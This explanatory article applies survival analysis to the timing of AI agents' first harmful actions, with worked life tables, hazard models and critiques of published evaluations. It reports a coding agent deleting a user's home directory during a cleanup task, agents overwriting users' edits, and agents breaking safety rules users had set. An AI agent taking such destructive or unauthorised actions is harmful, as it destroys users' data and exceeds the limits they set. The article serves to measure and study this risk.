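# Hazard-rate and survival models for when AI agents take harmful actions

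## What is the hazard rate of a harmful action?

The hazard rate of a harmful action is the probability that an AI agent takes its first harmful action at a particular step, given that it has taken none in earlier steps. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Doctors use it to study the time from diagnosis to death, and engineers use it to study the time until a machine part breaks. For an AI agent, the "lifetime" is the stretch of work before the first harmful action. Data of this kind are scarce. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 multi-step evaluations of agent safety and found that only 26 had released step-by-step records, some of them incomplete.

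### An agent that deletes the wrong files

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Each cycle is a step. A whole run, from the first instruction to the end, is an episode, and the ordered record of its actions and observations is a trajectory. Episodes usually have a budget, a cap on how long they may continue. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), delay, money and energy among the things a budget can limit.

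In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task before he stopped it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reportedly filled in the wrong path for the home directory and ran a command that erases a directory and its contents. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave an explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), that covered most of the cases the company looked into. The agent had full access to the machine with no sandbox (an isolated area that contains mistakes). It tried to redefine HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's path, to set up a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

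To apply the vocabulary to a simplified version, suppose a user asks the agent to clear out temporary files and leave everything else alone. The agent lists the folders at step 1, creates a temporary directory at step 2, tries to point HOME to it at step 3, and runs a check at step 4. At step 5 it deletes the directory HOME refers to, which is still the user's real home directory.

The first unsafe action is the earliest one that crosses a safety boundary, which the analyst has to fix in advance. In the same trajectory, the first unsafe action comes at step 5 if the boundary is "destroys data that the user wanted to keep", but at step 3 if it is "changes system settings without permission". Published definitions also differ on whether a blocked action counts. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter that checks an agent's actions before they run, places the event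 at the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazard if it went ahead. A deletion that a sandbox blocks therefore still counts. Bouke defines the event as an actual effect outside the agent's permitted scope, so a blocked attempt does not count and the episode continues.

### Why one rate per episode is not enough

OpenAI tests for accidents like Shumer's by planting a user's changes in the agent's working environment and scoring whether the agent avoids overwriting them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports avoidance scores of 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for the earlier GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of episodes without an overwrite, Sol overwrote the user's changes in about 17 episodes out of 100. The score does not show when in an episode the overwrite happened.

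Two agents can each do something unsafe in 5% of their 50-step episodes but at different times. Agent A takes unsafe actions only at step 1, because it sometimes misreads the instruction, while agent B takes them only from step 40 onward. Capping episodes at 30 steps would eliminate B's risk but not A's, and having a human approve only the first command would protect only against A. If both agents ran for 500 steps, A's risk would stay at 5%, but B's could not be predicted from the 5% figure.

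The same gap makes it hard to interpret improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An agent that is half as likely to misbehave at each step would produce that result, but so would one that is just as likely to misbehave at each step and finishes in half as many steps. These two agents would behave quite differently on a task that takes all day.

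### Hazard, survival and censoring

Let T be the step at which the first unsafe action comes. The hazard at step t is

hₜ = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

where the bar means "given that". The denominator contains only episodes that are still running at step t and have so far been safe; statisticians call them the episodes at risk. The survival function S(n) is the probability that no unsafe action has occurred by step n. To survive n steps an episode has to survive each one in turn, so

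S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

and the probability of at least one unsafe action within n steps is 1 − S(n). The formula does not require the steps to be independent of each other, because each hazard is already conditional on having survived the steps before it.

Many episodes in real logs end before anything unsafe happens, perhaps because they reach their 50-step budget or the server crashes. These episodes are called censored, because the analyst knows only that T is larger than the last recorded step. Discarding them would overstate the agent's risk, since most of the safe episodes would be lost, and treating them as safe forever would understate it. Survival methods count each censored episode in the hazard rate's denominator for the steps it ran and leave it out after that.

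Bouke treats an exhausted budget as censoring only if the test's design fixed the limit in advance, regardless of what happened in the episode. If an operator stops episodes that start to look suspicious, the remaining ones are unusually safe, and the estimated hazard at later steps is too low. In 79 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, the published results do not separate running out of budget from failing, so no one can calculate from them how many episodes were at risk at each step.

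When an episode ends because the agent has finished the task, the unsafe action can no longer occur. Completion is therefore a competing event, and a full treatment needs its own estimator. The simplest approach counts completion as censoring, as in the following life table for 100 episodes.

| Step | Episodes at risk | First unsafe action | Finished safely | Hazard | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
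| 1 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 2/100 = 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 3 | 17 | 3/90 = 3.3% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 70 | 7 | – | 7/70 = 10.0% | 85.3% |

The last column is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard way to estimate a survival function from censored data. It multiplies the observed chances of getting through each step: 0.980 × 0.967 × 0.900 = 0.853.

Twelve of the 100 episodes contained an unsafe action, so a plain count would give 88% survival. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is lower, at 85.3%, because 25 episodes had finished before step 3, the most dangerous step. It describes a hypothetical batch in which every episode continues for all three steps, and it is right only if those 25 would have been as risky at the later steps as the episodes that continued. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of about four percentage points by the usual formula. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes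 from step 3, where the fewest episodes are left. Estimates for later steps are generally less precise for this reason, and those are often the steps of most interest.

Calculating the hazard at each turn requires counting all the episodes that were still safe and running, including those that never turned unsafe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, includes an analysis of 170 unsafe episodes. In 93 of them (54.7%), the earliest unsafe behaviour came within the agent's first two turns. The hazard may be highest at the start, but these figures can't establish that because they leave out the safe episodes. Suppose 1,000 episodes begin, 10 turn unsafe at step 1, and 900 finish safely there. Of the 90 that continue, 5 turn unsafe at step 2. Two thirds of the unsafe actions came at step 1, yet the hazard rose from 1% to 5.6%.

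Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, do have the denominators, though for an event unrelated to harm. They ran agents built on eight language models through 84,540 episodes of a version of the marshmallow test, in which the agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps and end the episode, or hold out for a larger one. The event is taking the small reward, and agents that never take it are censored at step 20. About 6% took it at the first step, and afterwards the hazard averaged less than 1% per step. The pooled curve hides large differences between the models, which are all either small or old by now. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's spiked early and Llama 3.1 8B's had two peaks, one of them late. These patterns roughly match agents A and B in the example above.

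### Constant hazards and half-lives

A life table has a separate hazard for every step, and when events are rare, most of those estimates will be zero or very noisy. Analysts therefore often assume that the hazard follows a simple shape. The simplest is a constant hazard h, which gives S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ. Survival then decays exponentially, and its half-life is the number of steps after which half of the episodes would have had the event. At a hazard of 1% per step, the half-life is about 69 steps.

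Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to results from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The event is failing a task, and the length of a task is the time a human needs for it. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under a constant hazard, the time horizon is the half-life. The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Whether a constant hazard fits these data is in dispute.

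Ord also points out that, under a constant hazard, an agent that has worked without trouble for 200 steps is exactly as likely to take a harmful action at the next step as an agent that has just started. There is at least one reason to doubt this for file deletion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while they were working. The hazard at a step would then depend on what had happened earlier in the episode.

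The half-life is not a very practical measure for harm, as opposed to task failure, because hardly anyone would run an agent until it had a 50% chance of having caused harm. With a constant hazard of 0.1% per step, the half-life is 693 steps, but the cumulative risk reaches about 1% after ten steps.

The constant-hazard model is still a useful baseline, at least for comparing test results. Suppose two tests both find an unsafe action in 10% of episodes, but one uses episodes of 10 steps and the other episodes of 100. Under a constant hazard, the first result implies about 1% per step and the second about 0.1%. Bouke makes the general point that a rate at a single budget is not a hazard per attempt. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about the shape of the hazard, and a constant hazard is the simplest.

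### The Weibull model

The Weibull model lets the hazard rise or fall. It is easiest to write down in terms of the cumulative hazard H(t), which is roughly the sum of all the hazards up to time t. Survival is then S(t) = e^(−H(t)). In the life table above the hazards add up to 0.153, which gives a survival of 85.8%, close to the Kaplan-Meier figure of 85.3%; the smaller the hazards, the better the match. The Weibull model sets

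H(t) = (t/s)ᵏ

where s is a scale that stretches or compresses the time axis and k is the shape. When t equals s, the cumulative hazard is 1 and survival is about 37%, whatever the shape. If k is 1, the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to time, and the model reduces to the constant hazard. If k is below 1, it grows ever more slowly, so each further step adds less risk than the one before. If k is above 1, each step adds more.

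The shape makes a very large difference once episodes get long. Here are three imaginary agents that all have a 5% risk of an unsafe action within 50 steps:

| Shape k | Hazard over time | Risk by step 10 | Risk by step 50 | Risk by step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 2.3% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | constant | 1.0% | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | rising | 0.2% | 5% | 99% |

A 50-step test could distinguish these agents only if it recorded when unsafe actions occurred, not just the final rate, and produced enough of them to fit k.

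With a single k, the model's hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level, so it cannot fit the two peaks that Bogdanov and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B (again, for taking a reward early). A fitted k below 1 also does not prove that an agent becomes safer as an episode goes on, because the same curve appears when each episode has its own constant hazard and the riskier episodes drop out first.

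### Which clock?

The unit of time so far has been the step, but it could also be the tool call, the token, the minute of wall-clock time, or the minute a human would have needed. Bouke found 17 different units in the 102 evaluations. Another 2025 paper, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, measures time as the number of responses drawn from a model for the same prompt until an unsafe one appears, rather than following an episode. A well-behaved model might have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe response on each draw, so if a test draws ten responses per prompt, nearly every observation is censored.

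Hazards on different clocks are not comparable, and converting units does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one agent makes four quick tool calls a minute with a hazard of 0.5% each, and another makes one slow call a minute with a hazard of 1%. The first agent has half the hazard per call but about twice the hazard per minute. An agent can also do the same work in fewer steps by packing ten commands into one script. Sub-agents, like the one that issued the fatal command in Shumer's case, make steps even harder to count, because the analyst must decide whether to include their steps in the main agent's count or give them their own clock.

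Changing the clock can also change the hazard's shape. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 1% per step, but its steps take ten seconds at the start of an episode and a minute near the end. Its hazard per minute then falls from about 6% to 1%. An analyst who measures time in steps will fit a k of 1, while one who uses timestamps will fit a k below 1 to the same trajectories. Both fits are correct, so readers need to know how time was measured to interpret a claim that the hazard falls over time.

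The best clock depends on the purpose. Steps are the natural choice for unsafe actions, since the agent can take such an action at each step. Wall-clock time matters for supervision, because a person has seconds or minutes to interrupt a deletion, however many steps the agent takes in that time. Tokens are convenient when the budget is in tokens.

Human-equivalent minutes allow comparisons between very different tasks, but they measure the size of a task, not how far an agent has got within an episode. METR's curves show that agents fail more often on tasks that take humans longer, but not at which minute of a two-hour task an agent went wrong. Ord's half-life therefore comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, whereas a Kaplan-Meier curve follows the same episodes from one step to the next. An analyst can compute the hazard on any of the other three clocks if the log stores a step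 number, a running token count and a timestamp with every action.

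## How does risk per step become risk per episode?

Suppose an analyst goes through an agent's logs and finds that one action in 1,000 crosses the safety boundary. A company now wants to run the agent for 1,000 steps at a time and asks how many of those episodes will contain an unsafe action. If every step has the same risk p and no step depends on any other, the episode risk after n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

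If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. If the steps aren't independent, the same average rate could mean a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 100% for a 1,000-step episode. The risk is lowest when the unsafe actions are concentrated in a few episodes, and highest when they are spread out so that every episode has one.

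### The independent formula

In the debate about language models, the formula is best known from a 2023 argument by Yann LeCun. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) retells it, a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time will write 100 tokens without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and its chances with much longer texts are close to zero. The event here is a wrong token, not a harmful action. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that real models don't deteriorate like this and often correct themselves mid-answer. It attributes this to a small number of "key tokens" that account for most of the risk, while grammar and context leave little room for error in the rest.

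Unequal risks alone don't make a long text more likely to be error-free, though. Suppose a 100-token text has ten key tokens with a 10% risk each and no risk anywhere else. The average risk is still 1% per token, and the chance of an error-free text is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, slightly lower than the 37% for a uniform 1% risk. But the number of key tokens may grow more slowly than the text, which would help. If a 1,000-token text also has only ten key tokens, its chance of being error-free stays at 35%, whereas a uniform 1% risk would reduce it to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

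The same goes for unsafe actions. If an agent spends most of a long episode reading files and runs no more commands than it would in a short one, it may have hardly any more opportunities to destroy something. In that case, the n in the formula should be the number of opportunities, and the analyst has to decide which steps count as opportunities.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the formula to agents, but only as a baseline, partly because an agent can make an error, repair it and still finish the task. This objection matters less for harm, because the first unsafe action has still happened even if a later repair, such as restoring a deleted directory from a backup, may limit the damage.

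### The exact product

Under any kind of dependence, the episode risk is one minus the survival function:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This formula looks almost the same as the one for independent steps, so it is easy to put the wrong numbers in. The hazard hₜ covers only episodes that have been safe so far. People usually have an unconditional rate instead, which is the share of all episodes in which the action at step t is unsafe, whatever happened earlier. Using unconditional rates in the formula is correct only if they equal the hazards, as they do when the steps are independent.

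*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product of per-step success rates can be far from the success rate for the whole episode. Its example is a two-step task in which both steps succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50%. In hazard terms, an agent that got through step 1 has no risk of failing at step 2, because the coin must have landed heads. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, but no agent gets through both.

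In a safety log, the mistake can come from counting unsafe actions after the first one. An agent that has misunderstood which folder it may edit could make 50 unauthorised changes in a row. All 50 count towards the unconditional rates, but only the first should count towards the hazard.

A lower limit on the hazard gives a lower limit on the episode risk. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove that if the hazard is at least ε at each of n opportunities, whatever safe history came before, then the episode risk is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This holds however the steps depend on each other. Their event is the agent breaking a safety rule that the user gave earlier, such as a rule to ask before deleting emails. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove the same inequality for chatbots, where the event is an unsafe reply to someone who spreads a harmful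 request over several turns.

Shen and colleagues also show that a hazard above zero at every step does not guarantee an eventual violation. If the hazards are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time, their sum never exceeds 2%, so the episode risk never does either. A violation becomes certain in the long run if the lower bounds on the hazards add up to infinity, as they do for any constant ε above zero.

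Most benchmark results can't be used as ε, because ε has to hold after every possible safe history. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 103 scenarios, five times each. In 11.5% of the matched pairs of runs, the agent obeyed a safety rule when the current task restated it, but broke the rule when it appeared only earlier in the conversation. With ε set to 11.5%, the formula gives a 71% risk over ten tasks. But for someone who gives the agent the same kind of task ten times, the risk could be close to zero or close to 100%, because 11.5% is an average over scenarios and the model may fail nearly every time in some and never in others.

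### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

The unconditional per-step rates alone still put a lower and an upper bound on the episode risk. The risk is at least the largest single-step rate, because every episode that is unsafe at that step counts as an unsafe episode. It is at most the sum of the rates, because the sum counts every unsafe episode at least once.

If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the risk per episode can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one episode in 1,000 is unsafe at every step and the others never are. It is 100% if every episode contains exactly one unsafe action, at a random step. Neither case is realistic, but the per-step risk alone doesn't rule them out.

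Over ten steps the limits are 0.1% and 1%, and the independent formula gives 0.996%. So when the rates add up to a small number, assuming independence gives nearly the highest possible risk. Even for longer episodes, the true risk is at most about 1.6 times the formula's answer. If the rates add up to s, the formula gives at least 1 − e⁻ˢ, while the upper limit is s or 100%, whichever is smaller. The ratio of the upper limit to 1 − e⁻ˢ is greatest when s is 1, where it is 100% to 63%. The formula can overestimate the risk by much more than it can underestimate it. In the example, it gives 63% when the true risk could be as low as 0.1%.

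If the unconditional rates are right for every step, the formula that assumes independence tends to overestimate the risk per episode. It can underestimate that risk when an analyst has measured the rates only in the early steps and they are higher later.

The sum of the rates is also the average number of unsafe actions per episode. Li and colleagues use it to measure the risk of a conversation. It can exceed 1, and one episode with 100 unsafe actions adds as much to it as 100 episodes with one each. That may be right if every unsafe action does separate damage, but the company wants to know how many episodes will be affected, and the sum doesn't measure that.

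Another option is to treat the whole episode as a single observation, which allows the steps inside it to depend on each other in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for deciding which agent runs to accept, merges the steps' risk scores into one score per run, then chooses a cut-off that keeps the expected loss from accepted runs below a set level. Counting unsafe episodes also treats each episode as one observation, but the count is valid only for episodes like those in the sample, so an analyst who has only 50-step episodes can't count what happens in 1,000 steps.

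### Three agents with the same average risk

Differences between episodes are probably the easiest kind of dependence to picture. Suppose each episode has its own constant risk per step, perhaps because only some instructions are ambiguous, and that steps within an episode are independent. All three agents below have an average risk of 0.1% per step.

| Risk per step in each episode | Hazard at step 1 | Hazard at step 1,000 | Episode risk over 1,000 steps |
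|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every episode | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Varies along a beta distribution | 0.1% | 0.009% | 21% |
| 10% in 1% of episodes, zero in the rest | 0.1% | practically zero | 1% |

In the last row, 1% of episodes have a 10% risk at every step and the rest have none. Each risky episode is almost certain to turn unsafe within 1,000 steps, so the episode risk is 1%. If allowed to continue, each risky episode contains about 100 unsafe actions, so the average over all episodes is 0.1% per step.

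The middle row uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 99.9 the mean is 0.1%, but more than half of the episodes have a risk per step below one in 100,000, while about 2% have a risk above 1%. The hazard at step t works out as

hₜ = a/(a + b + t − 1) = 0.1/(99 + t)

The hazard starts at 0.1% and has halved by step 101. With these hazards, the exact product gives a 79% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, so the episode risk is 21%. Episode risk would take roughly 100,000 steps to reach 50%, compared with 693 for the agent in the first row.

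The hazard falls in the last two rows only because the riskier episodes drop out first. Statisticians call such unobserved differences between episodes frailty.

For the agent in the last row, a short test could lead the company to overestimate the risk. In a 50-step test, about 1% of episodes would turn unsafe. Treating the 1,000-step episode as 20 independent copies of that test gives a risk of 18%. The true risk is still about 1%, because nearly all the episodes that turn unsafe do so by step 50.

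### A hazard that rises

Underestimating the risk of long episodes is more worrying than overestimating it. Suppose an agent's hazard at step t is 0.00005t, so it rises to 0.1% at step 20 and 1% at step 200. The hazards of the first 20 steps add up to 0.0105, so a 20-step test would find an unsafe action in about 1% of episodes. Multiplying that by ten would put the risk of a 200-step episode at about 10%, but the actual risk is about 64% because the hazard keeps rising.

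The hazards of the first 200 steps add up to 1.005, almost a hundred times the total for the first 20, and the exact product gives an episode risk of 63.5%. A test of 100 episodes of 20 steps each would probably not reveal this danger, because it would produce about one unsafe action, and a single event is almost no evidence of whether the hazard is rising.

The estimate fails even if the steps are independent of each other, because the analyst has applied the average hazard of the first 20 steps, about 0.05%, to later steps where the hazard is up to twenty times as high. Checking a log for correlations between steps would not reveal this. The analyst needs either longer episodes or a reason to believe that the later steps resemble the earlier ones.

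Something like this seems to happen with wrong answers on repetitive tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors accumulate faster than the independent formula predicts once a task exceeds a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items. Tasks of that length are still well within the amount of text the models can take in at once. The paper describes the pattern with a model borrowed from physics, in which the correctness of each item influences that of all the others. Without those influences, the model reduces to ordinary exponential decay. However, the physics model doesn't describe how the answers are generated one after another, and an error rate that rose from item to item would also produce faster-than-exponential decay.

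### Chains of API calls

Experiments on real agents can show how far off the independence formula is, although the ones below all measured task failure or wrong moves, not harm.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that consist of calls to web services. The tasks are set in 13 generated "worlds", each a simulated service with a storyline of up to 20 segments. Each segment is a separate task, such as fetching a reading after an access token has expired, and is also part of longer chains, in which some segments need an identifier created in an earlier one. To pass, an agent has to leave the workspace in the right state, produce a data trail that proves it made the necessary calls, and give a final answer that matches the reference field by field. Each model attempted every task five times.

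The same segments occur both alone and in chains, so pass rates on the separate tasks can be used to predict pass rates on the chains, assuming independence. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% (0.949²⁰) on 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7% of them. The other models also passed more often than predicted. Pooled over all 19 models and nine of the full-length worlds, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. For two-segment chains, the two rates were nearly equal, at about 84%, so the gap grows with chain length.

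These figures come from very few worlds, so the 90% interval around GPT-5.5's 72.7% pass rate is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, though even its lower end is above 35%. In two of the worlds, none of the 19 models ever passed the full chain, possibly because the grader checked steps that the instructions did not mention. Without those two worlds, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 88.9%.

Wan and colleagues warn that part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last segment and any earlier segments it depends on, so an agent can skip or fail the others and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-segment chains in the nine worlds used a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per segment. The 35% prediction assumes that an agent must succeed at all 20 segments. An agent that skips a segment also avoids its risk, so n = 20 is too high for many of these runs.

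The paper's other explanation is that an agent that copes with a world's early segments tends to cope with the later ones too. The paper does not separate the two effects, so the 33-point gap does not measure dependence between steps. Failures do appear to cluster, though. In two of the nine worlds, the pass rates on the full chain were 4.2% and 17.9%. By simple arithmetic, those two worlds account for 169 of the 219 failures, and the models passed about 92% of attempts in the other seven. This resembles the agent with a few very risky episodes, except that the risk is concentrated in particular worlds. Most of the failed runs in those two worlds did the work correctly and got only the final answer wrong.

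### Measured dependence between steps

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence more directly in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps across 134 games. The simulation's planner can work out how many moves the agent still needs to reach its goal, and a step counts as a mistake if it increases that number.

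| Steps | Chance of no mistake, from multiplying unconditional rates | Actual share without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% |

In these figures, the hazard is about two thirds of the unconditional rate, which counts all mistakes, so an analyst who confused the two would misstate the risk per step. Over the first 20 steps, the unconditional rate implied by the table averages 3.5% per step and the hazard 2.3%. Over the next 30, they average 4.1% and 2.7%. The hazard is lower in both stretches, but it doesn't fall as the episode goes on.

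Lin and colleagues summarise the dependence by correlating success at a step with having made no mistake before it. Across all episodes, the correlation is 0.079. Some of this arises because certain games are harder, so they also compared repeated attempts at the same game, and the correlation dropped to 0.035 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). Even such weak correlations matter over 50 steps, because the same correlation produces a larger gap between the hazard and the unconditional rate as fewer episodes remain free of mistakes. In the paper's formula, the gap is proportional to √((1 − R)/R), where R is the share of episodes without a mistake so far.

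The result depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. If a step counts as successful only when it brings the agent closer to the goal, the correlation within games rises to 0.395. For a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.265 under this stricter definition but only 0.021 under the original one, with an interval that includes zero. The definition of an unsafe action would presumably matter in a similar way. An agent could change files outside the project many times in a row in one episode, but it is unlikely to delete the home directory twice.

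For comparison, Lin and colleagues gave models chains of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. Correlations between errors were close to zero in three of the four conditions and 0.089 in the other, where the model solved maths problems in a single conversation. The dependence between errors was thus generally stronger when each action changed the situation the agent faced next.

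In that one condition, the agent also estimated its own chance of success at each step. Multiplying these estimates gave a far too optimistic forecast. Overconfidence at individual steps contributed 0.468 to the discrepancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, while dependence between steps contributed only 0.048. Overconfidence is therefore a bigger problem than dependence for anyone who gets per-step risks by asking the agent.

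### Do correlated errors make long tasks exponentially worse?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion about correlated errors. The event is task failure. They argue that if each step fails with probability ε and failures have a positive correlation ρ, the probability of failing a task of T steps grows at least as fast as ε·e^(ρT), which they call "exponentially worse than the independent case". They ran ten open-weight models through 23,392 episodes on 396 tasks. In their standard setup, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person at most five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

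If ε is fixed, the probability of at least one failure can't grow as ε·e^(ρT), because it is never more than Tε, the sum of the step probabilities. For ε = 0.1%, ρ = 0.1 and T = 100, Tε is 10%, while ε·e^(ρT) is about 22, or 2,200%. A claim about growth rates allows for a constant factor, but with any such factor the exponential would still eventually exceed both Tε and 1.

Positive correlation in fact works in the agent's favour. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

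p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

which goes up with ρ. For more than two steps, correlations between pairs don't settle the matter. But if a step is at least as likely to succeed after a clean run as it is on average, the chance of getting through all the steps is at least as high as the independent formula predicts.

If step failures are positively correlated but their average number stays the same, they bunch together, which tends to leave more episodes with no failures than under independence. The appendix of *Beyond pass@1* correctly shows that positive correlation adds variance to the number of failed steps, and that the extra variance grows with the square of T, but Khanal and colleagues then infer that the chance of no failures must be lower than under independence. Two agents in the earlier table are counterexamples. For the one with all its risk in 1% of episodes, the appendix's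 upper limit on the chance of a clean 1,000-step episode is about 10⁻²², but the true chance is 99%. For the beta-distributed agent, the limit is 0.3% and the true chance is 79%.

The paper's practical advice is wrong for the same reason. Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. But at the same error rate, spreading the errors more evenly would generally mean that more tasks contained at least one error.

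Their data don't show an exponential effect either. They treat long tasks (30 to 120 minutes for a person) as about four times the length of short ones, so independence predicts a long-task success rate equal to the fourth power of the short-task rate. Eight of the ten models in the paper's results did better than that. Mistral 24B succeeded on 62.6% of long tasks, more than double its predicted 29.5%. Qwen3 30B, which the paper cites as evidence, did worse than predicted, at 22.2% against 33%. On medium tasks, however, six of the ten models fell below the square of their short-task rate. Mistral Nemo, the paper's other example, was one of the six, but it beat its prediction on long tasks.

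Such comparisons are weak evidence because the short and long tasks are different tasks. Khanal and colleagues point out that documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process may need only four to eight tool calls. They also see a sign of correlated errors in the larger share of long-task episodes that end before the agent completes the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But the first part of a two-hour job may be harder than the first part of a five-minute one. *APIFlow-Bench* partly avoids this problem by using the same segments alone and in chains.

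Long episodes are riskier than their first steps suggest if an ordinary mistake raises the chance of a later unsafe action. Khanal and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to persist in an error after making a wrong tool call or forming a wrong hypothesis. Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.1% per step until it makes a harmless mistake, which happens at 1% of steps, and 1% per step from then on. Its risk over 100 steps is about 32%, compared with 9.5% if the hazard had stayed at 0.1%. In this example the hazard rises during the episode, so the average risk per step is higher too. The mistake must also come before the first unsafe action to have this effect. If an unsafe action makes later ones more likely, the episode may do much more damage, but the probability that it contains at least one stays the same.

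## How is the hazard estimated when episodes also end for other reasons?

Most agent episodes end without an unsafe action, but for different reasons. The agent may finish the task, or it may stop safely by reporting that it can't do the task or by handing it to a person. A person or an automatic monitor may intervene, or the episode may use up its budget.

Completions and safe stops are competing events, and an exhausted budget censors the episode. The analyst can treat an intervention as a competing event to estimate the agent's risk with its supervisor, or as censoring to estimate the risk without one.

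### How agent episodes end

Agents often run out of budget on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 command-line tasks, allows 90 minutes per task. In 518 of the 660 runs that did not solve the task (79%), the agent was still working when time ran out. In another 19%, the agent stopped too early on its own, and errors in the test software ended the rest. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses another command-line benchmark, 11.8% of the timed-out trials still passed, because the grader checks whatever state the agent has left behind.

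A success rate alone doesn't show whether episodes failed because they ran out of budget. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tests agents on chains of tool calls and found a success rate of 91.2% for chains of 2 calls, 87.5% for 6, 85.0% for 14 and zero for 30. But 69 of the 80 episodes with 30-call chains exceeded a budget of 128,000 tokens, and none got past its 23rd call, so the drop to zero need not mean that ability suddenly collapsed. The event here is task failure, but in a safety test the same cut-off would overstate the agent's safety, because an episode that ended without harm at call 23 would count as safe for all 30 calls.

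People also end a fair number of episodes. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), fairly new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample classified by Claude, 12% of the agent's stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Some of these stops may have replaced an unsafe action, since a less cautious agent might have gone ahead without permission.

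After such a stop, the user often answers and the agent carries on, so the stop should count as an ending only if no further action follows. Bouke cites HopRefusalBench, a test of search agents in which further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals.

### One life table, two risks

In the earlier life table of 100 episodes, 12 turned unsafe by step 3 and 25 finished safely before that step. The risk by step 3 is 14.7% if completion is counted as censoring and 12% if it is counted as a competing event.

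The 12% is the cumulative incidence, the share of all episodes that turn unsafe within three steps, allowing for those that finish first. A company needs this number to estimate how many of its next 100 episodes will do damage. The 14.7% is the share that would turn unsafe if no episode could finish early, or, in the words of *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, "as if nothing else could happen before". It is more relevant to someone planning to give the agent longer tasks, so that fewer episodes end after a step or two. But it assumes that the 25 finished episodes would have been as risky as the others if they had continued, which can't be checked from the log.

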